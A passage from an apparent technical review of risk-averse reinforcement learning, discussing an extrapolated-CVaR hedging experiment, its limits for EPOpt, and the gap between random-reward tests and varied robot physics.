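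*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removed this obstacle by differentiating the estimate through the simulated losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained a network with four hidden layers to hedge a financial option by trading the underlying asset to offset the option's losses. Both policies below used ε = 0.001, one with the ordinary CVaR estimate and the other with the extrapolated one. The last two rows cover only market scenarios in which the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%.

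| Hedging error (lower is better) | Ordinary CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all scenarios | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Mean, extreme scenarios | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme scenarios | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The extrapolated version did much better in the extreme scenarios, and its overall average was no worse. However, in a separate test with four runs per method, both methods reached similar CVaR after about 20 of 50 training rounds. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the results for extreme scenarios don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

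Two requirements limit how useful this approach could be for EPOpt. The simulated losses must change smoothly with the policy's weights, whereas EPOpt can treat the simulator as a black box. The distribution of extreme outcomes must also be possible to estimate from moderately bad ones. In the driving example, every episode without a crash returns 3,000, so a curve fitted to those episodes could not predict a loss of 200,000.

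### Random rewards and varied physics

None of the experiments described here varied a robot's mass, friction, damping or inertia. The tests of return capping used random guard charges, travel costs, bets and landing bonuses. The tests of quantile gradients used random rewards, as did Luo and Delage's tests of predictive gradients and the main experiments on policy mixing. The tests of the hedging network used random market movements. The guard in the continuous maze comes closest to EPOpt's setting because its presence is hidden and fixed for an episode, but it changes only the reward, not how the agent moves.

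This difference could matter in practice. With random rewards, the agent can usually reduce its risk by avoiding a region or landing elsewhere. A hopper can't change its body, so the policy has to learn movements that work on unusual ones. Successful episodes on ordinary bodies may help preserve a good gait, but they may teach little about keeping a very heavy hopper upright.

Hidden bodies also make it harder to set a baseline. A value network trained on the whole batch predicts an average over bodies that look alike in a given state. Good actions on a heavy body may get negative weights only because that body usually earns less. EPOpt's baseline compares bad episodes only with one another, which could be a benefit that would not show up in tests with random rewards.

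Return capping could also fail if impossible bodies fill the worst fraction even under the best policy. If those bodies all give the same return, the theoretically correct cap equals that return, and the policy learns nothing. A higher cap would let the policy learn from the solvable bodies, but the proof would no longer guarantee the best CVaR.

These methods also don't make rare events more common, so an event missing from a batch still can't influence the update. Combining one of these methods with CeSoR's sampler could address both problems when the engineer controls the relevant parameters. Mead et al. and Luo and Delage both suggest such combinations but leave them for future work.
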